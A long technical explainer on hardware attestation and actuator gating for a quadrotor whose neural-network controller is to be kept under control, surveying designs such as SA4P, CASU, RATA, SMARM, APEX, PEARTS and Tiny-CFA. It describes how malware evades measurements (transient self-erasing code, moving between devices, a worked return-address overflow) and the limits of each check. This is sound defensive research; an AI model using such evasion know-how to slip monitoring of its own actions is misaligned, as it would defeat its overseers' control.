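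The guard blocks signals differently depending on the wiring. On open-collector lines, where chips signal by pulling a shared line down to ground, the guard holds the line at ground with a transistor. A compromised chip could then change the voltage by at most about 10 mV (3.3 V × 6 / 2,006), which a digital input reads as zero. On push-pull lines, where the chip drives the voltage both up and down, forcing the line to ground could damage the hardware, so the guard uses a buffer that disconnects the two sides and leaks at most 0.25 µA. For analogue signals, an amplifier circuit holds the output at the supply voltage.

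Motor outputs on a flight controller are usually push-pull, so the quadrotor would need the buffer. A chip with TrustZone-M does not need the extra circuit, because the guard runs in the Secure World and switches the Non-Secure World's access to the relevant pins on and off.

De Vaere and colleagues checked the circuits with calculations like the one above. They checked the protocols with Tamarin, which can prove that a protocol model has certain properties even when an attacker controls the network. Besides pairing and authorisation, they verified a regular exchange of messages that lets the manager detect when someone has removed or re-paired a guard. The proofs do not cover the code that implements the protocols.

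Tamarin represents the order of events but not their duration, so limiting how long a grant can be used needed a further argument. Suppose the guard issues its challenge at time t₁ and the manager sends its grant at t₂. Tamarin established that t₂ comes after t₁ and that access can begin only within the 20 ms limit. Access therefore begins before t₁ + 0.02 s and ends before t₁ + 10.02 s. Since t₁ is earlier than t₂, the device can use the grant for at most 10.02 s after the manager sends it.

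### One grant, 5,000 actions

A request took 6.16 ms on average over 468 trials with the guard on its own 110 MHz microcontroller. The network accounted for 4.32 ms and the serial link between the guard and the main chip for 1.47 ms, while the guard's own processing took less than 0.1 ms. The manager, a laptop on a wired network, granted every request, so requests could take longer with a radio link or a real policy. De Vaere and colleagues expect a request to take less than 1 ms with a TrustZone guard and a faster network connection.

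A request takes 6.16 ms, which is longer than three 2 ms steps of the quadrotor's control loop, so the manager cannot approve each motor command. A single 10 s grant covers 5,000 commands, and the guard checks none of them.

Shorter grants would reduce this number. If each grant lasted 0.2 s and the drone requested the next one 0.1 s before expiry, a grant would cover 100 commands. With SA4P's message sizes, traffic would rise from about 90 bits per second to about 9,000, which is still modest. But a radio gap of just over 0.1 s would cut the motors.

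De Vaere and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which a conventional control loop sits behind the guard and the device needs permission only to change the loop's target. Everything behind the guard must then be trustworthy. The arrangement works for a heater with a simple thermostat. On the quadrotor, the neural network is itself the fast loop, so it would sit behind the guard meant to restrain it and would have to be trusted too.

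SA4P enforces the manager's decision but does not attest software. Each request identifies the device and the kind of access it needs, but a corrupted controller can send the same request as an intact one. De Vaere and colleagues propose, but did not build, a version that combines SA4P with attestation. The device would attach attestation evidence to each request, and the manager would refuse the request if the evidence failed verification.

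The 20 ms limit would be too short for measuring a 7,096-byte policy, which would take about 57 ms on a 110 MHz chip at VRASED's rate from the previous section. Raising the limit to 100 ms would weaken security only slightly, because access would still end within 10.1 s of the grant. But VRASED halts the control loop while it measures, so the drone could attach such evidence only on the ground.

### Shared keys and public keys

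The table compares the cost of cryptographic work on two microcontrollers with the same type of core, the Cortex-M33.

| Operation | Clock speed | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a grant with a shared key | 110 MHz | 0.05 ms | De Vaere and colleagues |
| One Diffie-Hellman computation (public-key) | 110 MHz | 2,868 ms | De Vaere and colleagues |
| Sign and encode evidence in software | 64 MHz | 2,050 ms | Song and colleagues, *AuRA* |
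| Full mutual attestation in software | 64 MHz | 10,460 ms | Song and colleagues, *M-AuRA* |
| Full mutual attestation with hardware support | 64 MHz | 430 ms | Song and colleagues, *M-AuRA* |

On SA4P's chip, the public-key computation took about 57,000 times as long as the check with a shared key (a MAC). That ratio exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the chip has hardware for hashing and the public-key code was a compact software library. Still, a motor driver could check a MAC in 2.5% of a control step, while even accelerated public-key attestation takes more than 200 steps. The smallest chips may be unable to run public-key checks at all. *CASU* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2022) reports that neither creating nor verifying signatures was viable on an MSP430.

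It therefore makes sense for the quadrotor to divide the work as SA4P does. Pairing uses public keys and takes about 9 s, but it happens rarely, and every later message needs only a MAC. Each motor driver should have its own shared key. If a whole fleet used one key, anyone who extracted it from a single motor driver could forge approvals for all the others.

### Tying each output to real inputs

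A timed grant lets the controller send any command while the gate is open, whereas authentic execution restricts the commands themselves. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (Scopelliti, Pouyanrad and colleagues, 2022) defines authentic execution roughly as the property that an application produces a physical output only if a sequence of physical inputs has occurred from which its source code would produce that output.

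Their example is an irrigation system. Sensors in a field measure soil moisture, and software modules near the sensors detect flooding and send a message to another module, which shuts off the water. Each module runs in an enclave, an area of memory that the hardware protects from all other software on the same chip. The owner sets the system up in these steps:

1. The owner compiles the modules on a trusted computer and installs them on the devices.
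2. The owner attests each module, including the drivers that control the sensors and the tap.
3. The owner sets up authenticated connections between the modules, and between the modules and the physical devices.

From then on, the tap's driver accepts commands only from the attested module. An attacker who controls the operating system and the network cannot forge a flood warning or reorder messages unnoticed. The framework runs on Sancus, Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX, a comparable technology for larger processors.

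On the quadrotor, the sensor drivers, the network and the motor drivers would be separate modules, and each motor command would carry a MAC. Corrupted software elsewhere on the chip could then neither forge a command nor feed the network a false sensor reading. This guarantees only where a command came from, so a command from the approved network would still be authentic if it flipped the aircraft over in response to a real gust of wind.

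### Blocking code and forcing actions

CASU keeps unapproved software from running. A hardware monitor watches the processor and resets the chip if anything except the trusted update code tries to change the approved program or the settings that define where it is stored. It also resets the chip if the processor tries to execute an instruction from anywhere else in memory.

To install new firmware, the verifier sends it with a fresh authentication code. The update routine, stored in read-only memory, uses VRASED to compute the authentication code for the firmware it has received and installs the firmware only if the two codes match. It then produces an authenticated acknowledgement for the verifier. Because only another update can change the program, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues treat this acknowledgement as evidence of which software is on the device until the next update. A quadrotor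 with CASU would need no separate gate against unapproved firmware, since such firmware could never send a motor command.

Malware can also disable an ordinary root of trust by never calling it. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) addresses this by guaranteeing that a chosen event always starts a trusted routine, even when malware controls the rest of the software. The event can be a sensor reading, a timer or a network message. The hardware protects the interrupt settings that link the event to the routine, and it prevents anything from interrupting the routine or altering its data. If anything interferes, the chip resets and runs the trusted routine first.

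Aliaj and colleagues built three versions on an MSP430. One sounds an alarm when a sensor reading passes a threshold, one performs a task at fixed intervals, and one carries out network commands that malware would otherwise discard. They verified the hardware by machine but left the correctness of the trusted routine to whoever writes it.

GAROTA's routine could stop the quadrotor's motors on command, but malware might restart them as soon as the routine ended. To prevent this, the routine would have to keep control of the processor until a valid grant arrived. Nothing else can run during that time, so the method works only on the ground, because the flight software has to run every 2 ms in the air.

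### When stopping is dangerous

In the IETF architecture, a relying party does not treat a prover as compliant until it receives an acceptable result. This is the right default for a drone on the ground, because a mistaken refusal only delays the flight. But a quadrotor in the air stays up only while its rotors turn, so if a gate cut the motors at 20 m, the aircraft would hit the ground about two seconds later at roughly 20 m/s.

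None of the designs above prevents an attacker from stopping an actuator that should be running. SA4P blocks the use of an actuator without permission but doesn't ensure that permission arrives. If grants last 10 s, an attacker with a radio jammer could bring down every drone in range in about that time, without compromising any of them. CASU's resets create a similar risk, because an attacker who can make the flight software attempt a forbidden write can restart the chip in mid-air. Scopelliti and colleagues state that their framework gives no general guarantee of availability, since an attacker can suppress messages. They point to extensions and real-time operating systems that could provide a sufficient guarantee for autonomous control systems.

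Stationary machines can have the same problem. In the irrigation example, a tap that rejects commands from a module it can't verify will let a flood continue. The designer has to choose a safe state for each machine, and for some machines that state changes during operation.

When a grant expires, the gate could hand control to a small fixed program that lands the aircraft, rather than stop the motors. GAROTA's timer could guarantee that this program runs, but the program would have to run in every control step until touchdown, and it would need working sensors and a chip fast enough to fly the aircraft.

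A simpler choice is to check the controller before take-off and let the grant last until landing. SA4P allows this because one actuator can have several types of access with different time limits. A lost radio signal or an expired grant then cannot make the aircraft fall. But a ten-minute flight would rely on a single check for 300,000 motor commands.

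## Does the check still hold while the device is running?

A measurement describes a device's memory only at the moment the measurement is taken. If the quadrotor passes a check before take-off and then flies for ten minutes, the operator assumes that nothing changes the firmware during the flight. The time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap is the interval between a measurement and the action that relies on it.

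Repeating the check leaves less time between measurements, but malware can still run in that time. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* describes transient malware, which infects a device, stays active and restores the original software before the next check. Suppose a verifier checks a drone at 10:00 and 10:30. Malware overwrites part of the firmware at 10:10 and puts the original bytes back at 10:25. Both measurements match the reference value, although the drone ran altered software for 15 minutes. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) points out that keeping the schedule secret does not help, because the request arrives over the network and malware can detect it and erase itself before the measurement starts.

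A realistic interval between checks is half an hour. *ESAU* (2026), a scheme for attesting large groups of devices, leaves 30 to 60 minutes. Keylime, a framework for machines with a TPM security chip, checks every 2 s by default, but *ESAU* describes that as hard to achieve across a large network. Even in 2 s, the quadrotor's control loop runs 1,000 steps.

In a fleet, malware can also evade the check by moving between devices. If the verifier checks one drone at 10:00 and another at 10:05, malware can move from the second to the first in between, and both will pass.

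### A hardware record of the last change

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's design, RATA, extends VRASED with hardware that watches for writes to program memory, whether by the processor or by direct memory access. The hardware uses a small protected area to record the latest write, and it resets the chip if software tries to change that record. The measurement covers the record along with the firmware, so malware cannot misreport the record.

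The first version of RATA records the clock time of the last write. The verifier chooses a starting time t₀ and accepts the device only if the firmware is correct and the last write came before t₀. But few small microcontrollers have a secure clock synchronized with the verifier's.

The second version therefore records a challenge instead of a time. A write to program memory sets a flag. If the flag is set when the next genuine request arrives, the hardware copies that request's challenge into the record before the measurement begins. Otherwise the old challenge stays. The verifier knows when it used each challenge, so the device needs no clock. Both versions treat a restart as a change, because someone could have reprogrammed the chip over a cable.

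The table follows both records through the example above, for a drone that starts at 9:55.

| Time | Event | Program memory | Clock record | Challenge record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:55 | The drone starts | Original | 9:55 | Flag set |
| 10:00 | The verifier sends c₁ | Original | 9:55 | c₁ |
| 10:10 | Malware overwrites firmware | Altered | 10:10 | c₁, flag set |
| 10:25 | Malware restores the firmware | Original | 10:25 | c₁, flag set |
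| 10:30 | The verifier sends c₂ | Original | 10:25 | c₂ |

At 10:30 every byte of the firmware is correct, but the clock record shows a change at 10:25. The challenge record contains c₂, but would still contain c₁ if nothing had changed, so the verifier learns that something changed after 10:00, though not exactly when.

The second version works only if the device authenticates requests and the verifier never reuses a challenge. Otherwise malware could alter the firmware, restore it and then put c₁ back in the record by submitting it again. VRASED's optional request check prevents this by using a counter as the challenge and rejecting any value not higher than the last.

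De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon define security using a game that the attacker wins if the verifier accepts a device whose program memory differed from the approved content at some moment between t₀ and the check. They prove that anyone who could win this game could also break VRASED. The second version adds only 57 look-up tables and 27 registers to VRASED.

RATA also makes most checks faster. Once the verifier has checked the whole program memory, an unchanged record means the content is still the same, so the device needs to authenticate only the 32-byte record, which takes the same time whatever the size of the firmware. For 8 KB of program memory on an 8 MHz MSP430, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report that a check takes about 50 ms with RATA and 1 s with VRASED. The first check after a restart or an update still has to cover the whole program memory.

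An 8 MHz chip runs 400,000 clock cycles in 50 ms. A 128 MHz chip would take 3.1 ms to run that many, which is still longer than the quadrotor's 2 ms control step, although a 32-bit processor would probably need fewer cycles.

The records can also help rule out malware that moves between devices. Suppose the software on three drones last changed at 9:50, 9:55 and 9:58, and the verifier sent its requests between 10:00 and 10:05. If all three pass, the whole fleet was intact from 9:58, the latest change, to 10:00, the earliest request. If the latest change had come after the earliest request, there would be no such period, and malware could have moved from one drone to another.

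RATA detects changes but does not prevent them. In the example, the verifier detects the altered firmware at 10:30, after that firmware has controlled the aircraft for 15 minutes. CASU, from the previous section, would have reset the chip at the first forbidden write, but a reset in mid-air is also dangerous.

### A key that outlives the state it describes

DICE gives altered firmware a different attestation key, so when a device has the approved key, the verifier treats that as evidence that the device is running the approved firmware.

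*A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* showed that a device can keep passing attestation after its firmware has changed. The experiment used a 64 MHz Cortex-M4 microcontroller with a memory bug deliberately added to its firmware. Malware that entered while the approved firmware was running obtained the valid key and kept it, so the server went on accepting the altered device after restarts.

DICE had measured the firmware correctly each time. The weakness was that the same firmware always produces the same key, so the key was not tied to a single start-up, and the evidence remained valid after the device had left the state it described.

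The researchers recommend two remedies for most uses. One adds an input to the key derivation that changes at every start, such as a counter or a random number that the server sent before the restart, so a key from an earlier start no longer works. On the two-layer drone described earlier, this input would belong in the derivation of D1, because changing D0 would also replace the identity key that the manufacturer has registered.

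The other remedy limits how long the key is exposed. The firmware attests itself as its first action after start-up and erases the key before it opens any network service. It can't wait for a challenge from the server, so it uses a stored counter to prevent replays.

Both remedies check the software only at restart, so neither detects malware that enters after start-up until the next restart. The researchers also consider a timer that restarts the device unless the server keeps sending authenticated messages, but they warn against forced resets in safety-critical equipment such as car control units. Resetting a quadrotor in flight would also be dangerous, so it would have to restart on the ground.

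### Why measuring during operation is difficult

When a verifier requests a full measurement during flight, the measurement stops the control loop unless it can be interrupted. Allowing interruptions keeps the loop running, but it also lets malware move during the measurement to avoid detection.

*Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices* (Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first risk with a fire alarm that reads its temperature sensor every second. Measuring 1 GB of memory on the paper's example computer takes about 7 s. If a fire starts just after the measurement begins, the alarm stays silent until the measurement ends. A quadrotor has far less memory to measure, but it can only tolerate a much shorter interruption.

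One compromise is to lock memory, making it read-only, during the measurement while other programs continue to run. The device can lock all memory at the start and release each block after measuring it, so the result describes the memory at the start. Or it can lock each block as it reaches it and release everything at the end, so the result describes the memory at the end. Carpent and colleagues note that the second method can miss malware that erases itself during the measurement.

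Locking program memory would barely restrict the quadrotor, since its controller does not rewrite its own code in flight. But the lock requires memory-protection hardware that trusted code can control, and the smallest microcontrollers do not have it.

### Measuring on a schedule

*ERASMUS* separates measuring from reporting. A protected timer starts each measurement, and the device stores the result until the verifier collects it. Each record contains the measurement time t, the hash H(M) of the memory and a MAC over both. Malware can delete or damage these records but cannot forge them without the key, and the verifier can treat a missing record as a warning.

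Collecting the records requires no cryptography on the device. On a 1 GHz board, collection took 0.015 ms, whereas a new measurement of 10 MB took 286 ms. The schedule does need a clock that software cannot change. Otherwise, malware could let a measurement happen, delete the result, set the clock back and leave before a clean measurement replaces the deleted one.

In the earlier example, measurements every five minutes would have recorded the altered firmware several times between 10:10 and 10:25. But they would have missed malware that arrived at 10:11 and left at 10:14. ERASMUS can make the intervals irregular by deriving them from the secret key, so malware cannot be timed to avoid the measurements. Even so, if the intervals average five minutes and none is shorter than 30 seconds, a 30-second infection has only a 10% chance of coinciding with a measurement.

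Measuring more often quickly uses up the processor's time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon consider malware that needs a million cycles, or 0.125 s at 8 MHz, to enter, act and leave. To catch it every time, the device must start a new measurement before other software has run for that long. VRASED needs 3.6 million cycles to measure 4 KB, so the application would get at most 1 / (1 + 3.6), or about 22%, of the processor's time. Malware that only has to switch an output pin could be much faster, which would leave the application even less time.

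Scheduling measurements doesn't shorten them. ERASMUS took 7 s to measure 10 KB at 8 MHz. It suggests placing measurements between time-critical tasks, or letting an urgent task abort a measurement and repeating it later. Malware could then abort measurements too, so the verifier needs a way to judge whether each interruption was justified. The quadrotor has no 7 s pause in flight, so on a chip this slow it could measure itself only before take-off and after landing.

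### Measuring in a secret order

SMARM lets the control loop run during a measurement by dividing memory into n blocks and measuring them in a secret random order. Nothing can interrupt the measurement of a block, but other software can run between blocks. Malware can work out from the elapsed time how many blocks the device has measured, but not which ones.

Suppose the malware fits into one block. If it never moves, the device will find it, because it measures every block once. The malware's best strategy is to move to a random block before each measurement. After i measurements, n − i blocks remain. The chance that the malware has landed in one of them is (n − i)/n, and the chance that this block is next is 1/(n − i). The chance of detection at that step is the product of the two:

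(n − i)/n × 1/(n − i) = 1/n

The malware therefore escapes each step with probability 1 − 1/n. To escape a whole round, it has to do so n times:

P(escape one round) = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

With a new secret order each time, the rounds are independent, so the chance of escaping k rounds is about e⁻ᵏ.

| Rounds | Chance that moving malware escapes all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 7 | 0.09% |
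| 13 | 2.3 in a million |
| 14 | 0.8 in a million |

Carpent and colleagues state that 13 rounds bring the chance of escape below one in a million, but by this formula it takes 14. Larger malware is easier to catch because every block it fills has to escape. If it fills s blocks, its chance of escaping one round falls to about e⁻ˢ.

These figures apply only to malware that stays on the device. Malware that erases itself when the request arrives can escape detection in every round, so SMARM does not close the TOCTOU gap.

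SMARM's designers built it on a microkernel, a small operating-system core, for processors with virtual memory. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, July 2026) moved it to an ordinary microcontroller, a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 with TrustZone-M. The measurement code, the key and the secret order are in the Secure World. The Non-Secure World runs FreeRTOS or Zephyr, two common real-time operating systems, which schedule tasks with deadlines.

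Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon ran a task at 10, 100 or 1,000 Hz during the measurement and compared its rate with its rate when the measurement left interrupts on throughout. The task kept essentially its full rate with blocks of up to 1,024 bytes. Its rate fell to between 55% and 75% with 2,048-byte blocks, and to 27% on FreeRTOS and 32% on Zephyr with 4,096-byte blocks.

The published storage figures imply 512 blocks of 1,024 bytes. A full round took 490 ms, so checking each block stopped the other software for about 1 ms. Checking a 4,096-byte block would stop it for about 3.8 ms, which explains why a 1,000 Hz task slowed down but not why a 10 Hz task did.

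Lost clock ticks are a likely cause. Real-time operating systems often count time with an interrupt every millisecond. While interrupts are off, the chip can hold only one of these, and any others are lost. A clock that advances by 1 ms every 3.8 ms runs at about 27% of its proper speed, which matches the FreeRTOS result. A flight controller that relied on this clock would run late and miscalculate its velocities.

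Small blocks avoid the delays but make the secret order longer. Storing the order takes n⌈log₂ n⌉ bits of Secure World memory, or 576 bytes for 1,024-byte blocks and about 13 KB for 64-byte blocks. SMARM+ has two variants that use less memory. SMARM+PRNG stores one bit per block to mark whether the device has measured it, and picks the next block at random from those that remain. SMARM+FPE computes each position in the order with a cipher whose output is always a valid block number, so it needs only 16 bytes for the cipher's key material.

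| Variant | Block size | Secure memory for the order | Time per round | Energy per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMARM | 1,024 B | 576 B | 490 ms | 145 mJ |
| SMARM+PRNG | 1,024 B | 64 B | 526 ms | 153 mJ |
| SMARM+FPE | 1,024 B | 16 B | 726 ms | 221 mJ |
| SMARM | 256 B | 2,816 B | 521 ms | 155 mJ |
| SMARM+PRNG | 256 B | 256 B | 1,066 ms | 310 mJ |
| SMARM+FPE | 256 B | 16 B | 1,423 ms | 425 mJ |

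Measuring a 1,024-byte block could delay the quadrotor's control loop by half a step. A 256-byte block would stop the loop for only about 0.25 ms, which looks more acceptable, though nobody has tested it in flight. Fourteen rounds of SMARM+PRNG with 256-byte blocks would take about 15 s of processor time. They would take longer in practice because the controller also needs the processor, but they would still fit into a ten-minute flight.

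Measuring only the policy would be much quicker. At the rate of the 490 ms round, its 7,096 bytes would take about 7 ms, compared with the 57 ms implied by VRASED's cycle count. But malware could then hide anywhere in the unmeasured firmware.

Shuffled measurement suits an off-the-shelf chip better than RATA, which needs custom hardware. However, RATA gives malware no chance to escape detection, and it also detects malware that is no longer on the device. Proofs of execution, which show that a function ran and produced a given result, have a similar conflict with interrupts.

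### Memory that is supposed to change

RATA, ERASMUS and SMARM all depend on the verifier knowing what the measured memory should contain. That is reasonable for program memory, which changes only when someone installs an update, but data memory changes constantly. On the quadrotor, it holds the latest sensor readings, the estimated position and speed, the flight target and the network's intermediate results. If the controller continued to learn in flight, its weights would change there too.

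De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon leave data memory out of their definition of security. They assume a chip that cannot execute instructions from data memory, so malware has to enter program memory before it can run. But an attacker can also do harm without adding code. If a fault in the radio software let someone overwrite the estimated altitude, the approved controller would respond to the false value. The firmware's hash would still match, and RATA would record no change.

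Carpent and colleagues explain why a reference value is not enough for memory that changes while the device is running. If a region of memory has only a few valid states, the verifier can compute the expected measurement for each. If it has too many, the device can send the verifier a copy of the content, or erase the region before the measurement if the content does not matter. A flying drone cannot erase its position estimate. It could send a copy, but the verifier could only read the estimate, not check whether it was right.

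*ERAMO: Effective Remote Attestation through Memory Offloading* extends attestation to data memory and to the peripherals that software controls through memory addresses. The verifier still has to decide which contents are legitimate. To judge an altitude estimate, for example, it would need to know the sensor readings and instructions that produced the estimate.

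## Can a device prove what its code did?

A microcontroller can hold the right code and still send a false result. Suppose the operator asks the quadrotor for its battery voltage before take-off, and a measurement confirms that nobody has altered the firmware function that reads the voltage. Malware elsewhere in memory could still skip the function and send an invented number, or let the function run and change its result before the radio transmits it. The measurement covers only the function's code, so it matches the reference value in both cases.

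Proof of execution is evidence that a named function ran from start to finish after the verifier's request and produced the output that the device returned. SMART, the 2012 design, jumps directly to the code it has just measured, but this guarantees only that the code starts. Malware could interrupt the code and never let it resume, a reset could stop it early, or direct memory access (DMA) could change its output.

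### A flag that software cannot write

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, extended VRASED to provide such proofs. Their design is now known as APEX, though the preprint calls it VAPE. It adds a single bit, EXEC, which the hardware controls and no software can write. A proof takes these steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge c, the addresses of the function and the addresses where its output should go.
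2. Ordinary software on the device writes these values into a small metadata area and jumps to the function's first instruction. The hardware sets EXEC to 1.
3. The function runs and writes its output O.
4. VRASED's measurement code computes σ = HMAC(KDF(K, c), F ‖ O ‖ m), where F is the function's code and m is the metadata, including EXEC.
5. The device returns σ and O. The verifier recomputes σ from its own copy of F, the received O and metadata in which EXEC is 1, and accepts if the two values match.

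The hardware clears EXEC if any of the following happens before the measurement is complete:

- The processor enters the function anywhere but at its first instruction, or leaves it before the last.
- An interrupt or a DMA transfer occurs while the function is running.
- Anything changes the function's code or the metadata.
- Anything other than the function writes to the output area.
- The chip resets.

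After that, only a new run from the first instruction can set EXEC to 1 again. The flag is already 1 while the function is running, but malware cannot exploit this. To start the measurement code early, the processor would have to leave the function before its last instruction, and leaving early clears the flag.

The rule about metadata prevents malware from using an old result to answer a new challenge. Without it, malware could run the function properly while the battery was full, keep the result, and request a proof for the old voltage when a new challenge arrived an hour later. The device has to write the new challenge into the metadata, and this clears EXEC.

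A violation of APEX's rules invalidates the device's proof but does not restart the device, whereas a violation of VRASED's rules resets the chip. APEX is therefore less dangerous to a moving machine.

Together, VRASED and APEX add 302 look-up tables (about 16%) and 44 registers (about 6%) to an MSP430. APEX accounts for most of the look-up tables and VRASED for most of the registers. APEX also needs nine more bytes of working memory. The function runs at full speed because the hardware works alongside the processor, but measuring the function and its output takes about 900 ms at 8 MHz if they fill 8 KB. A model checker took about three minutes to confirm that the combined hardware satisfies its twenty formal rules. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues then proved that anyone who could forge a proof of execution could also break VRASED.

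### Authentic readings

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues tested APEX on a fire sensor with an 8 MHz MSP430, a temperature and humidity sensor, a buzzer and a radio. Software on such a chip reads a sensor through a fixed memory address wired to one of the chip's pins. The function's code contains that address, so a valid proof establishes that the reported temperature came from the right pin and that nothing changed it after it became digital. They added about 30 lines of C to adapt the existing open-source program.

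The same method works for commands. A second function switches the buzzer on, waits two seconds and switches it off, and a proof shows that the chip sent those signals. The proof cannot show that the buzzer made a sound, just as proof of a temperature reading cannot show that nobody held a lighter under the sensor.

The proven function can be anything from a sensor reading to one neural network inference, but APEX does not protect data that the function keeps between runs, and it does not keep readings secret. VERSA, a 2022 design from the same research group, lets software read a sensor's pins only if the verifier has authorised that software, so malware cannot obtain the reading.

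### Proofs that allow interruptions

Nothing else can run on the chip for two seconds while the fire sensor's buzzer function waits. Under APEX, any interrupt that arrives during the function clears EXEC, including the timer interrupt that a real-time operating system needs to switch between tasks. Turning interrupts off preserves the proof but makes other tasks miss their deadlines. ASAP, a 2022 extension of APEX, lets the function handle its own interrupts but still forbids all others.

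Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, replaced the ban on interruptions with a record of them. Their design, PEARTS, runs on an ordinary chip with TrustZone-M and needs no changes to the FreeRTOS operating system. They require five properties:

- **Unchanged code.** The function's code stays the same from the start of the run until the device has reported on it.
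- **Unchanged order.** The function starts and ends at the right instructions, and after an interruption it resumes where it stopped.
- **Unchanged data.** Other software does not influence the function's memory, its registers or the settings of the sensors it uses.
- **Visible delays.** The verifier can see how long each interruption lasted.
- **Working scheduler.** The operating system can still run other tasks on time.

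PEARTS keeps the function's code and data in a region of memory that it switches between TrustZone's Secure and Non-Secure worlds. While the function runs, the region is Non-Secure. When an interrupt arrives, code in the Secure World saves the point where the function stopped, records the time and makes the region Secure. It then passes the interrupt to FreeRTOS. If other software tries to access the region or a sensor that the function is using, TrustZone raises a fault. The Secure World records the attempt but allows it, because the other task may be urgent.

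FreeRTOS cannot schedule a function that is repeatedly moved to where FreeRTOS cannot access it, so PEARTS has it schedule a "shadow task" instead. Each time the shadow task runs, it calls the Secure World to resume the real function. When the function finishes, the Secure World authenticates the function's hash, the challenge, the output and the two records. The verifier rejects the result if the records show interference or an unacceptable delay. A compromised operating system can still prevent the function from running, but then the verifier gets no proof.

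On a 110 MHz Cortex-M33, handling an interrupt and returning from it took up to 204 clock cycles, or about 1.9 µs. With PEARTS, eight test programs ran 10.6% to 19.8% slower when run alone and 11.6% to 26.8% slower alongside eight other tasks. Other tasks slowed by 10.5% to 16.1% while a proof was in progress.

Interruptions explain little of this slowdown. At 1,000 per second and 204 cycles each, they take about 0.2% of the processor's time. The likelier cause is the fixed work at the start and end of each proof, which takes at least 0.11 ms in total. That adds at least 15% to a program that runs for 0.7 ms. Because this work is fixed, longer functions should slow down proportionally less.

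The fixed work would take about 5% of a 2 ms control step on the quadrotor. The records in the tests were 84 to 244 bytes, so a proof for every step would produce at least 42 kB per second. Occasional proofs of important readings would be more practical over a radio link.

### Ten lines and one branch

Proof of execution assumes that the function has no exploitable bugs. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) points out that APEX does not by default protect against control-flow attacks, which change the order in which a program's instructions run without changing the instructions.

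The following program receives a radio message and then runs the quadrotor's motors for a ten-second test, unless the battery is too low.

```
 1  call the routine at line 7
 2  if battery < limit, jump to line 5
 3  switch the motors on
 4  wait 10 s
 5  switch the motors off
 6  stop
 7  read the message length n
 8  copy n bytes of the message into an 8-byte buffer
 9  send an acknowledgement
10  return
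```

When line 1 calls the routine, the processor stores the number 2 in data memory, and line 10 uses it to return to line 2. Line 8 never checks that n is at most 8, so a longer message runs past the end of the buffer and can replace the stored 2 with a 3. The program then returns to line 3, skips the battery check and starts the motors.

Every instruction is unchanged, so the measurement matches. The program also ran from start to finish without interruption, so a proof of execution would be valid too.

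Control-flow attestation gives the verifier evidence of the path the program took. The device records the destination of every call, return and branch.

| Run | Log | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charged | 7, 2, 3 | Valid |
| Battery low | 7, 2, 5 | Valid |
| Return address overwritten | 7, 3 | Invalid: line 10 must return to line 2 |

C-FLAT, which Abera and colleagues published in 2016, introduced this technique. At each branch, it inserts a jump to TrustZone's Secure World, where protected code adds the branch's destination to a running hash, much as a TPM extends its registers. The device returns only the final hash, and the verifier compares it with the hashes of all valid paths.

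The ten-line program has two valid paths, but a program with 30 such branches in a row has 2³⁰, or more than a billion. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) adds that the verifier can tell from a hash that a path was invalid but not which path it was, so it cannot learn how the attack worked. Most later designs therefore send the log itself.

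### Logging without new hardware

Special hardware can record every branch a program takes, but it needs too much logic and memory for the smallest chips. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues estimated that LiteHAX, the least demanding such design they considered, would nearly double an MSP430's look-up tables, quadruple its registers and need 150 kB of memory, more than twice what the chip can address.

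*Tiny-CFA* needs only APEX. Before installation, a tool adds instructions that make the program write each destination to a log. The log is part of the program's output, so APEX's proof covers it.

The message that overwrote the return address could also overwrite the log, so the tool adds a check before any write whose address is unknown until the program runs. If a write would overwrite the log, the program halts before reaching its last instruction and the device cannot produce a valid proof.

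### Recomputing the run

An attacker can also do harm without changing the program's path. Suppose the ten-line program stores the battery limit in memory just beyond the return address. A still longer message could overwrite the return address with its correct value and then set the limit to zero. The program would return to line 2, find that 5% charge is above the limit, and start the motors. The log would show 7, 2, 3, the same as for a charged battery.

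Data-flow attestation detects this by recording the program's inputs as well. DIALED, which builds on *Tiny-CFA*, defines an input as any value that the program reads from outside its current working area, such as a sensor reading, a network message or an argument from other software. It keeps the log small by leaving out intermediate results. The verifier has the code, the path and the inputs, so it can rerun the program on its own computer. In the example, rerunning the program with the logged message would show line 8 writing past the end of the buffer.

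The table compares what the verifier can detect with each kind of evidence.

| Event | Measurement | Proof of execution | Control-flow attestation | Data-flow attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malware replaces the output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A message changes the return address | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A message changes the battery limit | No | No | No | Yes |

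In their 2024 overview, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues compared the overhead of Tiny-CFA and DIALED on a syringe pump, a fire sensor and an ultrasonic range finder. Tiny-CFA increased code size by 85% on average and DIALED by 130%. The programs took roughly 2% to 65% longer to run. Neither design needs hardware beyond APEX, but both suit only small, self-contained operations whose logs the device can store and send.

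They also had weaker assurance than APEX. No design for control-flow or data-flow attestation had been formally verified at the time, mainly because nobody had found a way to prove that the tool inserts the extra instructions correctly.

### Attesting whole control operations

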